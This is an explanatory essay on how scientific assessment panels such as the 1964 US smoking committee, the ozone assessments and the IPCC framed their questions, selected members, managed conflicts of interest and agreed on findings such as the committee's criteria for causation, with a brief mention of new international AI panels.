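# Scientific assessment panels: how they form consensus, and the attempts to build one for AI

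## What a scientific assessment panel is for, and how its question is set

A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts who review the existing research on a disputed risk and jointly state what it shows, usually at the request of a government or an international body. Such panels have judged whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, whether the gases in spray cans thin the ozone layer, and how far human activity warms the climate. Three are the usual models. The US Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health (the 1964 committee) first met in November 1962 and reported on 11 January 1964. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) have issued a series of ozone assessments since the 1980s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates from 1988. Its members are governments, and scientists write its reports.

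Two newer efforts apply the idea to artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on general-purpose AI. Work on it began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) consists of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026.

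Such a body produces an assessment, a joint expert judgement of what existing research shows, written for people who must make a decision. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines the term slightly more broadly, as any formal effort to gather selected knowledge and publish it in a form meant to help decisions, and allows it to include new research. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part and who issued the result. Confidential advice to a minister doesn't count because it isn't published. The narrower definition, under which a panel does no new experiments, fits the older panels better, and the people who planned the 1964 committee wrote it into the committee's remit.

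Researchers who publish an original study are responsible only for the finding it adds, while an assessment panel is responsible for judging what many findings show together, including the ones that conflict. By the early 1960s, researchers had published 29 studies comparing the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of other people. The studies varied a good deal in quality and critics attacked the whole method, so another study of the same kind would not have ended the argument.

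A survey of experts, by contrast, collects each person's opinion separately and reports the range of answers. The respondents need not read the same evidence, answer one another's objections or sign a common text. This makes a survey quick and preserves disagreement, but an official who reads one learns what experts believe and little about why.

A regulator's ruling has legal force, but the question it answers is set by statute. While the 1964 committee was at work, the US Food and Drug Administration considered cigarettes under a 1960 law on the labelling of hazardous substances, which covered products that were toxic, corrosive, flammable and so on. The agency ruled that cigarettes were not hazardous in any of the listed ways. The committee's question was whether smoking harms health, and within about a year it had concluded that smoking does. *Clearing the Air* (2024), a history of the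 committee by Charles LeMaistre, Donald Shopland and Emmanuel Farber, describes the agency's ruling. LeMaistre and Farber were members of the committee, and Shopland worked on its staff.

### Three tests of an assessment

A panel can get the science right and still have no effect. Clark and colleagues led a long comparison of environmental assessments and concluded that an assessment had influence only where its potential users found it credible, salient and legitimate. Before studying the cases, they had expected scientific quality and links to officials to explain most of the difference between the influential assessments and the rest.

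Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) define the terms in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. Credibility is whether a user thinks the information meets scientific standards. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they rely on proxies such as the participants' names, the procedure, or the organisation's record. Salience is whether the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time for it. Legitimacy is whether the user regards the process as fair and unbiased, and believes it took account of people in the user's position.

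Cash and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why there are three criteria. If one scientist advises one official, the main danger is that the scientist answers a question the official does not have, which is a failure of salience. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must also decide whom to believe, which is a problem of credibility. If a second official with other interests joins, the two officials will argue about whose concerns shaped the inquiry, which is a problem of legitimacy. A global panel faces all three problems at once, with thousands of scientists and nearly every government involved.

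Because users make these judgements, one audience can accept a document that another rejects. Trying to improve one of the three also tends to damage the others. If officials help frame the question, the answer is more likely to be useful to them, but it may look politically tainted. Excluding officials protects the scientists' credibility, but the scientists may then write something nobody needs.

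The standard example of that last outcome is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which UNEP presented in November 1995 to the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. It ran to more than 1,000 pages and involved more than 1,500 scientists, according to Cash and Clark's *From science to policy* (2001). The national delegates had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored the report.

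The three tests are useful, but they are not established laws. Clark and colleagues drew them from case studies and say they set out to explore propositions, leaving others to test hypotheses. The tests also risk being circular, because anyone looking back at an assessment that had no effect can usually find some audience that thought it irrelevant or unfair. They work best as a list of separate ways an assessment can fail, each of which a panel's founders can do something about in advance.

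Much of what a panel can do depends on its question. Clark and colleagues contrast two accounts of how that question is set. In one, officials understand their problem well enough to put a clear question to scientists, who answer it on their own. In the other, officials, scientists and affected groups work out the question together as they go along. The smoking inquiry ended up close to the first, though it took a year of pressure before anyone in the US government would ask a question.

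### Smoking: from a request for remedies to a question of fact

On 1 June 1961 the presidents of four health organisations wrote to President John F. Kennedy to ask for a presidential commission on smoking. They led the American Public Health Association and three charities: the National Tuberculosis Association, the American Heart Association and the American Cancer Society. In the letter's central passage, which LeMaistre and colleagues print, the four presidents took the weight of the evidence that smoking is harmful as their starting point and said little more about it. They wanted the commission to examine what business, charities and government owed the public, and to recommend ways to protect people that intruded as little as possible on "the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals".

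The White House passed the letter to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, where an undersecretary drafted a refusal. On 29 June, Kennedy told the charities that a new commission would go against his policy of abolishing such bodies. Harold Diehl of the Cancer Society asked for a meeting with the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, who headed the US Public Health Service. Diehl got no reply, and in October the society's board recommended giving its letters to the press if the private approach failed. The meeting took place on 4 January 1962.

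Terry was an ally. On 1 February he proposed a national commission to his department, warning of "many touchy areas" involving public relations and the effect on an important industry. On 16 April he sent a longer proposal with seven reasons for acting. Britain's Royal College of Physicians had just published a report naming cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer and bronchitis. Italy had moved to forbid tobacco advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, had asked the Public Health Service for technical guidance on how cigarettes should be labelled and sold, so at least one agency needed the answer to make a decision. Both proposals stalled in the department.

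At a press conference on 23 May, the reporter L. Edgar Prina asked Kennedy whether he accepted the findings on smoking, cancer and heart disease, and what the government should do about them. "That matter is sensitive enough and the stock market is in sufficient difficulty," Kennedy began, and he promised a fuller answer the following week. The White House then asked for Terry's proposal and approved it, and on 7 June Terry announced an expert committee. LeMaistre and colleagues treat Prina's question as the turning point, though they grant that nobody can know what would have happened without it. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* credits the British report instead. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since the British report had already made it hard for the government to keep doing nothing when Prina's question made its inaction embarrassing.

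Terry's announcement still asked the committee to evaluate the evidence and make "whatever recommendations may be appropriate". Less than seven weeks later, on 24 July, he met representatives of the health charities, the American Medical Association, several federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. They agreed to split the work into two phases, which removed recommendations from the committee's mandate. In Phase I, a committee of scientists would review all the available data and judge the nature and size of the health hazard. Phase II would deal with what to do, and nobody would decide how to run it until Phase I was over. The reasons on record are that remedies called for other kinds of expertise and that many of them fell outside the health field, under other agencies.

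The Public Health Service had already answered the Phase I question twice. In 1956 the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and two federal institutes set up a study group, which looked at 16 studies from five countries and found that heavy cigarette smoking causes lung cancer. In mid-1957 the then Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, called excessive smoking "one of the causative factors". In November 1959 he wrote that the evidence implicated smoking as the principal factor in the rise of the disease. The American Medical Association and the tobacco industry challenged him at once.

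So Terry was asking for a second opinion on his own agency's position, and by his own account the evidence had grown stronger since the agency took it. He could hope to gain mostly legitimacy. Burney's statements came from officials, and the 1956 group had the Cancer Society among its founders, so anyone who disliked the conclusion could attribute it to the people who had reached it. In 1962 the likely objectors helped to write the terms before any conclusion was reached, and they could strike names from the list of candidates. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the tobacco companies later praised Terry's fairness in carrying out the plan.

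The split probably helped to keep the Tobacco Institute involved, since its president could take part in an inquiry into evidence without conceding anything about advertising or taxes. The breadth of the question may have helped too. Terry said that the study would also look at air pollution, car exhaust, occupational hazards and radiation, which were the main rival explanations for the rise in lung disease. Any finding against cigarettes would then have to take these explanations into account. The broader question also took longer to answer. Terry hoped to finish Phase I in about six months, but it took more than a year.

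### Ozone: from competing reports to a standing request

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the stratosphere, break up in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and harms plants and sea life. Within about two years around 1980, at least half a dozen bodies reviewed the hypothesis, including NASA, the US National Academy of Sciences, the European Community and the British government.

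The reviews disagreed. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that a panel of the US academy had raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 7.5% to 16.5%, while a British government report concluded that scientists understood too little for such figures to mean much. Readers with something to lose could choose the report that suited them. Robert Watson, a British-born chemist who worked on the ozone problem at NASA, noticed that industry and others were focusing on the reports' differences and overlooking what they had in common. He set out to get the scientists to write one international report instead of separate American, British and German ones.

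The trade publication edie credits Watson with instigating the first unified international assessment of ozone depletion. That seems broadly right, though others worked on it with him and there had been an earlier joint report. *Introduction and Science Summary* (Watson, Brasseur, Schiff and colleagues, 1985), the opening chapter of the 1985 assessment, points to that report, which WMO and three US agencies sponsored in 1982 and to which more than 100 scientists contributed. The 1985 assessment was broader in scope. The same four bodies helped fund it, along with UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. NASA coordinated the work of about 150 scientists from 11 countries, and Brazil was the only developing country among them.

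The assessment was ready before the serious bargaining over CFCs began. In March 1985 governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on the ozone layer under which any later measures were to be based on relevant scientific and technical considerations. In May UNEP's governing council set a schedule for a possible protocol to control CFCs. The scientists reviewed their draft chapters in July and sent the text to the printers at the end of the year. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze the production and consumption of the main CFCs and then cut both by half.

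The sociologist Reiner Grundmann thinks it is wrong to conclude that the single report made the treaty possible. His *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes both the idea that science drives policy and the idea that policymakers need a unified assessment speaking with "one voice". The chronology gives him some support. Several governments had restricted CFCs on their own while the reports still disagreed, and the Vienna Convention came before the 1985 assessment was finished. But the convention contained no limits on any chemical, and the limits came only after the joint report. The assessment may have helped, but this order of events cannot show that the treaty depended on it.

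The Montreal Protocol made the request permanent. Article 6 requires the parties (the countries bound by the treaty) to review its controls from 1990 onwards, at least every four years, using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of qualified experts and decide the panels' membership and terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) reproduces the text and says that the arrangement separated assessment from political decisions.

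At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the parties endorsed four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Watson and Daniel Albritton of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) chaired the first science panel, according to UNEP. The technology and economics panels later merged. Over the first decade the panels delivered 60 reports. NOAA's list of major scientific assessments runs from 1985 to 2022.

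A panel that is asked to report repeatedly can answer its question in stages. The 1964 committee had to cover an enormous subject in one report, whereas the ozone scientists could set out what they knew and return to the rest a few years later with better data. The parties could also change what they asked. For WMO and UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994), governments defined the scientific information they needed at a meeting of the parties in Copenhagen in November 1992, and a steering group of researchers turned those needs into an outline the following June. The parties did the same in Vienna in December 1995 for WMO and UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998). Between full assessments there was room for narrower reports, such as the 1992 supplement on a single pesticide, methyl bromide.

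This is much closer to the second of the two pictures Clark and colleagues describe, and it partly explains why the ozone panels fared better than the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The ozone scientists were answering people who had a treaty to revise on a fixed date and had said what they wanted to know. Leadership is unlikely to explain the difference, because Watson had a leading role in both.

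### Climate: why governments wanted a body of their own

Climate research had its own series of assessments in the 1970s and 1980s. The one that changed the politics came out of a conference at Villach, Austria, in October 1985. Scientists from 29 countries warned of greater warming in the next century than any in human history, and urged work on a possible treaty. They attended as individuals, and the members of the small advisory group that WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up afterwards to follow the subject also served as individuals.

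Several governments were troubled that the findings came from a few scientists they had not chosen. Action on climate change would affect energy, transport and farming, and no finance ministry was going to accept costs on that scale on such a basis. In the usual account, the United States played the largest part in what followed. Its agencies disagreed. Some officials wanted to start work on a convention, while others, especially in the Department of Energy, distrusted the Villach findings and wanted more research first. Both camps could support an official assessment controlled by governments. WMO and UNEP created the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December.

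The suspicion behind the choice was old. Clark and colleagues note that many scholars of international relations expect governments to discount scientific information from abroad, on the assumption that other states use it to gain an advantage. A government that belongs to the panel, proposes authors and helps to settle the outline of each report has less reason to suspect that the report serves another state's interests, and will find it harder to disown. Governments also approve the summary of each report line by line. These arrangements make the panel more legitimate to the people who negotiate treaties, but may make it less credible to those who think that politicians should keep away from a scientific text.

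Every government had a seat on the IPCC, but this did not immediately make the process fair, because rich countries had most of the researchers who could write the chapters. Cash and colleagues describe how the IPCC's founders prioritized credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and how participants from developing countries soon objected that the assessment had too few of their scientists and too little of their point of view.

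Grundmann argues in *Ozone and climate* that the IPCC's architects assumed ambitious policy requires scientific consensus first, and that the history of ozone policy does not support this assumption. If he is right, a body that exists to produce consensus can give reluctant governments a respectable reason to delay action until there is one. That may well have been part of the IPCC's appeal in 1988 to the officials who wanted more research.

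The IPCC's mandate narrowed much as the smoking inquiry's did. In 1988 the General Assembly asked it for recommendations as well as a review, on subjects that included strategies for responding to climate change and elements for a possible convention. Two years later the Assembly asked a separate committee of governments to negotiate the convention. The IPCC continued to assess the evidence, under a rule that people usually shorten to "policy-relevant but not prescriptive". Its authors report facts that bear on a decision but do not recommend one. For example, they may say how fast emissions would have to fall for a given chance of keeping warming below a given level, but they may not tell governments to choose that level.

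### Keeping facts apart from recommendations

One reason to separate assessing evidence from choosing policy is competence. A pathologist can judge whether smoke causes tumours but has no special expertise in whether a tax is better than a warning label. The separation can also make agreement easier, because people who would never accept the same policy may still accept the same account of the evidence, or at least the same procedure for producing one. Finally, it leaves policy decisions to the people who are accountable for them.

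Separating findings from recommendations protects a panel from attack less than its defenders sometimes suppose. The Royal College of Physicians' 1962 report made seven recommendations to the British government alongside its findings. The tobacco industry had a rebuttal ready on both sides of the Atlantic, and the government did nothing. But according to LeMaistre and colleagues, the rebuttal was that the college had added little that was new and had no proof of causation. Both objections were to the findings, so leaving out the recommendations would not have prevented them.

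The main drawback is a loss of salience. In June 1961 the four health organisations, which already regarded the danger as established, had asked how to protect the public from it. Thirty-one months later they had an authoritative statement that the danger was real. Opponents of regulation have good reason to welcome a procedure that bars discussion of remedies until the experts have finished assessing the facts.

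The line is also hard to maintain. The 1964 committee found smoking to be a hazard "of sufficient importance in the United States to warrant appropriate remedial action". Calling a hazard important enough to act on is a judgement about policy, and the committee evidently thought that it could not describe the danger honestly without making one. It named no remedy and left that choice to politicians.

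In the 1999 synthesis for UNEP, the ozone panels estimated how the atmosphere would respond to each of several possible changes to the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, and assessed whether each change was technically and economically feasible. Delegates could use these estimates directly in negotiations, and the panels did not have to say which option they preferred. The IPCC's reports also rely mostly on conditional statements of this kind. Someone must still decide which options to analyse, and an option that nobody has analysed is at a disadvantage in negotiations. Under Article 6, that decision ultimately belongs to the parties, who write the terms of reference.

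## Choosing the members

The older panels chose their members in very different ways. The 1964 committee consisted of people who had never taken a public side on smoking. The ozone assessments rely on the scientists who do the research. The IPCC takes nominations from governments, and an elected committee then picks the authors, considering region, sex and experience as well as knowledge.

### Ten men with no public position on smoking

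The groups that met Terry on 24 July 1962 also agreed on who could serve. Terry would appoint about a dozen people skilled at interpreting scientific data in a relevant field. No member could represent an organisation or have taken a strong public position for or against smoking. Three days later the participants pooled their nominations into a list of 155 scientists and physicians, and Terry told them they could remove any name "for whatever reason".

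Only five names came off the list, according to LeMaistre and colleagues, and the tobacco representatives asked for none of the removals. That last point relies on the word of Peter Hamill, the Public Health Service physician who organised the committee's work. Hamill had some reason to defend the selection, because he did most of it. Officially Terry chose the members, but he let Hamill approach candidates and offer them places on the spot. Hamill submitted exactly ten names, and Terry and then Kennedy approved them all.

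In his notes on the choice, Hamill ranked lack of bias first and competence as a working scientist second, well ahead of prestige. He wanted "working thinkers not armchair philosophers" and a mixture of temperaments, including some dissenters and some calm, kind men. He also wanted at least one man whom the tobacco industry's research committee had been the first to recommend, and he chose two.

Several people Terry wanted turned him down, including Walsh McDermott, his choice for chairman. McDermott suggested LeMaistre. Mortimer Spiegelman, who also declined, suggested the statistician William Cochran. The nominating bodies were asked again about Cochran and two other late additions, and approved them unanimously. Terry served as chairman himself.

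| Member | Institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Stanhope Bayne-Jones | Retired, former dean of medicine at Yale | Causes of disease in populations |
| Walter Burdette | University of Utah | Surgery, genetics |
| William Cochran | Harvard University | Statistics |
| Emmanuel Farber | University of Pittsburgh | Pathology |
| Louis Fieser | Harvard University | Chemistry of cancer-causing hydrocarbons |
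| Jacob Furth | Columbia University | Cancer biology |
| John Hickam | Indiana University | Internal medicine, heart and lung physiology |
| Charles LeMaistre | University of Texas | Internal medicine, lung disease |
| Leonard Schuman | University of Minnesota | Epidemiology |
| Maurice Seevers | University of Michigan | Pharmacology of habit-forming drugs |

The best-known person to lose a post under the rule against public positions was a staff member. In August 1962 Terry named Herman Kraybill, a scientist from the National Cancer Institute, as executive director of the study. Kraybill then told a reporter from his home area that current information "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard", an opinion that went no further than Burney's statement of 1959. By 6 September the Tobacco Institute's public relations firm had sent the interview to the institute's members. Kraybill lost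 the post before the committee first met.

Nobody replaced him, so Hamill did both jobs until August 1963, when exhaustion and three ruptured discs in his neck forced him to take medical leave. Eugene Guthrie took over without a handover, and Mildred Bull, who had joined the project as Hamill's secretary, was the person who knew the state of the work.

### What the veto and the rule cost

Rutstein, who headed preventive medicine at Harvard Medical School, protested to the White House in August 1962, before Hamill had chosen anyone. He wrote that almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand, so the rule would exclude the best scientists and turn the selection into "a popularity contest". He wanted the government to choose the best people whether or not they had declared a view. He also warned of Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine in biology that owed its standing to political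 favour. Two of his Harvard colleagues later served on the committee.

He was right about whom the rule would exclude. Donald Shopland, who joined the committee's staff as a teenager, told the Cancer History Project (2024) that it "pretty much eliminated anybody who had done any work" on smoking and health. Publishing a result in this field amounted to taking a position. But the rule was even-handed, since it also excluded the statistician Ronald Fisher and Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic. The industry liked to cite their doubts about the evidence.

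So the rule shaped the committee far more than the veto did, since the veto removed only five of 155 names. The veto may also have discouraged charities from nominating people they expected the Tobacco Institute to strike, but the rule would have barred most of those people anyway.

The exclusions slowed the committee. Its members received some 7,000 unfamiliar studies and, according to Shopland, spent their first two meetings working out what to do with them. All but the retired Bayne-Jones had full-time posts, so they did much of the reading at night and at weekends. The Public Health Service had chosen them because they were not experts on tobacco, but it kept pressing them to work as experts would, by pooling their opinions and finishing quickly. LeMaistre and colleagues think the members' ignorance helped in one way, because without settled opinions to fall back on, they would not adopt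 earlier reviewers' conclusions and insisted on going through the evidence themselves.

The selection process also made some of the industry's critics distrust the committee. Nancy Jones of Hopkins, Minnesota, wrote to Terry to ask how a committee drawn partly from the tobacco industry's nominations could be unbiased. Other correspondents were sure that the industry had bought the result. If the committee had cleared cigarettes, or only called for more research, the process that protected it from the industry's criticism would have discredited it with everyone else.

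The committee found against cigarettes, and the industry could not dismiss the finding as easily as it had dismissed Burney's. It had been free to veto any of the ten men on the committee, and its own research body had been the first to propose two of them. None had a record of hostility to tobacco, and many smoked. Shopland says that, like other smokers, they did not want to believe the evidence at first. The finding was more persuasive because it went against many members' own habits, though critics complained at the time that the Public Health Service should have barred smokers.

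It is hard to tell how much the veto protected the report. The industry could still attack the evidence, as it had with the Royal College of Physicians. The veto probably mattered more to undecided people, such as doctors who smoked and editors who carried cigarette advertising, because the industry could no longer tell them that the government had packed the committee.

### Ozone: the people who do the research

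The ozone assessments rest on the assumption that active researchers are the best judges of research. A few co-chairs lead each edition. For the 2022 edition, governments could suggest experts, but scientists did the recruiting. According to WMO and UNEP, four co-chairs considered the governments' suggestions and formed a steering committee with scientific advisers from several countries to propose authors and reviewers. A letter also went to many scientists and policymakers in November 2020 to request comments on the outline and more names.

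In the plan for the 2014 edition, NOAA gave each chapter two lead authors, a group of coauthors and contributors, and two editors to make sure that the authors dealt properly with reviewers' comments. For the 2026 edition, due on 31 December 2026, NOAA planned to have lead authors in place during 2024 and full chapter teams by February 2025.

WMO and UNEP counted more than 300 scientists who wrote or reviewed the 1998 edition, and 310 for the 2006 edition. IISD (2014), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, reported 282 scientists from 36 countries for the 2014 edition. About 230 from 30 countries took part in 2022, when more than 100 experts reviewed the first drafts. These totals combine authors and reviewers, so they do not show how many people wrote. Shorter reports probably explain part of the fall since 2006. The 2006 edition had eight chapters and the 2010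 edition five, and the planners of the 2014 edition wanted to halve the length of the chapters again.

The contributor list that WMO and UNEP printed in 1998 shows how much this method differed from Terry's. It includes Mario Molina, who had helped to propose the CFC hypothesis and would have been excluded under the 1964 rule. It also includes scientists from DuPont, ICI and AlliedSignal, all of which had made CFCs, and Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group. The list does not separate authors from reviewers, so a person named on it may have written a chapter or only a page of comments. Still, the organisers evidently preferred to have interested parties inside the process, where other specialists could answer them.

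A small scientific community risks assessing its own work, and some people do return to the panels. Daniel Albritton, who co-chaired the first science panel in 1989, was still a co-chair in 2006. David Fahey of NOAA contributed in 1998, co-chaired the 2022 edition and is one of the four co-chairs that WMO and UNEP name for 2026. Two of those four work for US government agencies, one is at the University of York in England and one is at the University of Rwanda. The treaty's parties have asked the panels to involve more scientists from developing countries and to seek a balance of regions and sexes, but only "to the best of their ability".

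Atmospheric scientists who study how CFCs affect the ozone layer cannot say whether a refrigerator factory could manage without the chemicals. The parties to the Montreal Protocol put that question to a separate body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose committees include many engineers from the industries that made or used CFCs. An engineer who has tried to clean circuit boards without a CFC solvent knows which substitutes failed, what the others cost and how long it takes to change a production line. Much of this knowledge is never published, so a panel of outsiders relying on the literature would miss it.

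These engineers have different stakes in the answer. A firm that sells the old chemical gains if everyone believes it can't be replaced, its customers want whatever works at the lowest price, and a firm that sells a substitute wants the old chemical banned immediately. A committee that includes all three, unlike one made up only of producers, can test each group's claims against the others'. Neither kind of committee helps much when every firm in an industry would save money by delaying.

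Keeping the engineers on their own panel also protects the finding about the atmosphere, since nobody can object that DuPont's costs influenced the measurement of chlorine. But the separation is limited, because NOAA's plan for 2014 had the scientists obtain emissions figures and scenarios for future emissions through the technology panel. Any error or bias in those figures would carry over into the forecasts for the ozone layer.

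### Climate: nomination, selection and balance

Governments have more say over who writes for the IPCC. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments and accredited observer organisations nominate experts. The bureau of the relevant working group, a committee of scientists elected by the member governments, then selects experts from these lists and may add others whose publications it knows. The bureau reports to the governments on how it made the selection, and they give general guidance but do not vote on each author.

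Under the rules, a team of authors should reflect the range of scientific views and expertise, represent different regions, include both people who have worked on IPCC reports and people who have not, and balance men and women. At least one author, and normally two or more, should come from developing countries.

The IPCC (2025) chose 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees for its seventh assessment, which is now under way. Those chosen come from 111 countries. Slightly over half are from developing countries or economies in transition, compared with 44% for the sixth assessment, and the share of women rose from 33% to 46%. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counted only 90 countries, probably because it went by where scientists work and the IPCC went by citizenship. A Kenyan physicist at a German university would then add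 to African representation only in the IPCC's count.

The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025) describe the selection for Working Group I, which covers the physical science of climate. The working groups first ran almost 20 webinars, in several languages, to attract nominees from regions and groups that had supplied few. When nominations closed on 17 April 2025, staff sorted the 1,019 names by expertise. Bureau members picked 15 candidates for each chapter, then narrowed them to a provisional team of about nine. The co-chairs combined these choices into a core list, and the bureau settled on the chapter leaders on 10 June. After two more rounds of comment, the bureau met in Geneva on 30 June to finish the teams. Only two of the people selected declined.

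| Working Group I | Nominated, seventh | Selected, seventh | Nominated, sixth | Selected, sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 1,019 | 193 | 911 | 230 |
| From developing countries or economies in transition | 48% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Women | 32% | 43% | 25% | 27% |
| New to IPCC authorship or review editing | 83% | 61% | 76% | 62% |

For the sixth assessment, the share of women among those selected was close to their share of the nominations. For the seventh it was well above, because the bureau selected about 26% of the women nominated and 16% of the other nominees. Only 14% of newcomers were selected, compared with 43% of nominees who had served before. Experience is useful in a job with so many procedures, but a preference this strong also gives people who helped write the last assessment a large part in deciding whether to revise its conclusions.

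### Strong views and financial interests

The IPCC had no formal conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. It adopted one after a review by the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, recommended it. The task group that drafted the policy looked at the rules that international organisations apply to their salaried staff. In its proposal, published by the IPCC (2018), the group judged these rules unsuitable for volunteers and likely to discourage scientists from taking part.

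The IPCC's current text (2024) separates conflict of interest from bias. Bias is a strongly held point of view, and the remedy is to put people with other views on the same team. Someone has a conflict of interest if they could secure "a direct and material gain" from what a report says. Holding a view they believe to be correct is not a conflict if they don't stand to profit from it. The 1964 rule disqualified people for having published an opinion but did not cover shares in tobacco companies.

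Lead authors, review editors, bureau members and the professional staff who support them must fill in a form before they start. The form covers employment, consulting, research grants, investments, patents, expert testimony, seats on the boards of advocacy groups, speaking fees and travel funding. Only current interests count. The bureau that selects an author also judges that author's form, and can refer hard cases to a separate committee, which includes two members with legal expertise from WMO and UNEP. Someone with a conflict may resolve it by selling the shares or staying out of the relevant discussion. Under the policy, authors should also avoid approving, on behalf of a government, any text they helped to write.

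In exceptional cases, an author with an unresolvable conflict of interest may stay on if they offer a "unique contribution" and the committee thinks it can prevent harm to the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. This exception is sensible because in some narrow fields, such as a particular method of capturing carbon, nearly everyone with practical knowledge may work for a company that sells the technology.

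Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. The forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the relevant assessment ends. The system also depends on what people choose to disclose. According to an account released by the IPCC (2018), the committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's two bureaus in March 2013 and found no conflict. Some committee members had earlier complained that the forms contained little information, so this finding is weak evidence that there were no conflicts.

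### No stake or the most knowledge

The IPCC's definition is narrower than the ordinary idea of a stake. A scientist who has spent 20 years defending a result may find it harder to give up than a few thousand dollars' worth of shares, but the policy classes this attachment as bias. The ozone assessments accept the same risk, and both can do so because they are large. Working Group I has about 19 people per chapter, nearly twice the membership of the 1964 committee, so an author with a favourite theory will usually work with someone who doubts it. A panel of ten has no room for two or three specialists on every point, so it has more reason to exclude partisans.

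The choice between outsiders and specialists also depends on the state of the evidence. By 1962 the case against smoking rested on many studies that used a few methods, and a good statistician or pathologist could learn to judge them in a year. Tobacco experts could still explain their work to the committee as consultants without voting on the verdict. An outsider to atmospheric chemistry would have to master models and instruments that change between editions of an assessment, and would probably defer to the specialists without saying so.

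Terry's method therefore suits a dispute where the evidence is fairly mature and the losing side would otherwise blame the judges. Where the evidence changes quickly, or companies hold much of it, a panel without specialists risks being wrong. Mixed teams with disclosed interests seem better in those cases, though they will never look as impartial as Terry's ten men, who had taken no public position.

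Early signs of a badly chosen panel include strong candidates declining to serve and a public argument about the members before the panel has any findings. The 1964 committee had some of both. A more serious sign is a subject that only one member is thought able to handle. Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, was in charge of the chapter on cancer, the most important in the report. In Shopland's account, he gave too much weight to heredity and constitution. By late summer 1963 the chapter was in disarray. Fixing it depended on Schuman, the only member whose field was epidemiology, getting leave from his university. He took 30 days off and reworked the chapter around the population studies.

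On nicotine, nobody was in Schuman's position. Seevers, the specialist in habit-forming drugs, told the others that they had to use the World Health Organization's criteria, under which tobacco was habituating but not addictive. The committee accepted this. The Surgeon General's 1988 report concluded that nicotine is addictive.

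## Turning disputed evidence into an agreed statement

The members of the 1964 committee had no public positions to retract, but their own rules made it harder to agree on a text. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, all ten members had to support every conclusion, and there would be no minority report. They had a great deal of trouble with the word "cause".

### The argument over "cause"

When anyone said that smoking causes lung cancer, tobacco companies routinely cited the conditions that the bacteriologist Robert Koch set in the nineteenth century for proving that a microbe causes a disease. Investigators must find the microbe in every case of the disease, grow it outside the body, produce the disease by giving it to a healthy host, and then find it again in that host. Smoking cannot meet the first condition, because some people who have never smoked get lung cancer. The companies dismissed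 the remaining evidence as mere statistics.

Earlier groups had called smoking a cause of disease but convinced few of their opponents. Michael Shimkin of the National Cancer Institute, who thought another review unnecessary, jokingly called the new committee the "Flat Earth Committee". He said it would examine all the evidence that the earth was round and all the evidence that it was flat, then conclude that it was round. To convince more opponents than the earlier groups had, the members had to say what they would accept as proof of cause in a disease with several causes.

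The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health explained why it chose the word "cause" in *Criteria for Judgment*, the third chapter of its report. "Factor" seemed too weak, since it could mean any source of variation. A "determinant" was something without which the other factors have no effect, as hormones can be in breast cancer, and that would have been hard to claim for smoking. The committee chose "cause" because people already used it when discussing the subject and it conveyed "a significant, effectual, relationship" between smoking and a disease. It added that no member meant the word in an absolute sense, and that all of them took disease to be the net result of many influences.

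The qualification probably helped the panel agree as much as the word "cause" did. Burdette, the surgeon and geneticist, could sign a statement that smoking is a cause of lung cancer and still believe that heredity matters.

### Five criteria on a cigarette wrapper

The members still needed a way to decide which diseases they could say smoking caused. Hamill spent months on this with Cochran and Schuman, and they consulted many epidemiologists without finding a formula they could defend. In June 1963 he held a three-day retreat at Saratoga Springs, New York, with Schuman and two outside experts. Hamill recalled that at dinner on the last day, the epidemiologist Reuel Stallones wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper of his Lucky Strikes packet. The group added a fifth, and the full committee later adopted all five unanimously.

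The criteria apply to a statistical association between an exposure and a disease. Consistency means that different investigators find the association at different times and in different circumstances. Strength is how much the exposure raises the risk, which was roughly tenfold for lung cancer in male cigarette smokers. Specificity is how closely the exposure is associated with one disease. Timing, which was added late, means that the exposure comes before the disease. Coherence means that the association fits other evidence, such as whether heavier smokers run a higher risk and whether deaths rose after smoking did. The committee wrote that none of the five was enough alone, and that the last step was "a matter of judgment" that no statistical method could replace.

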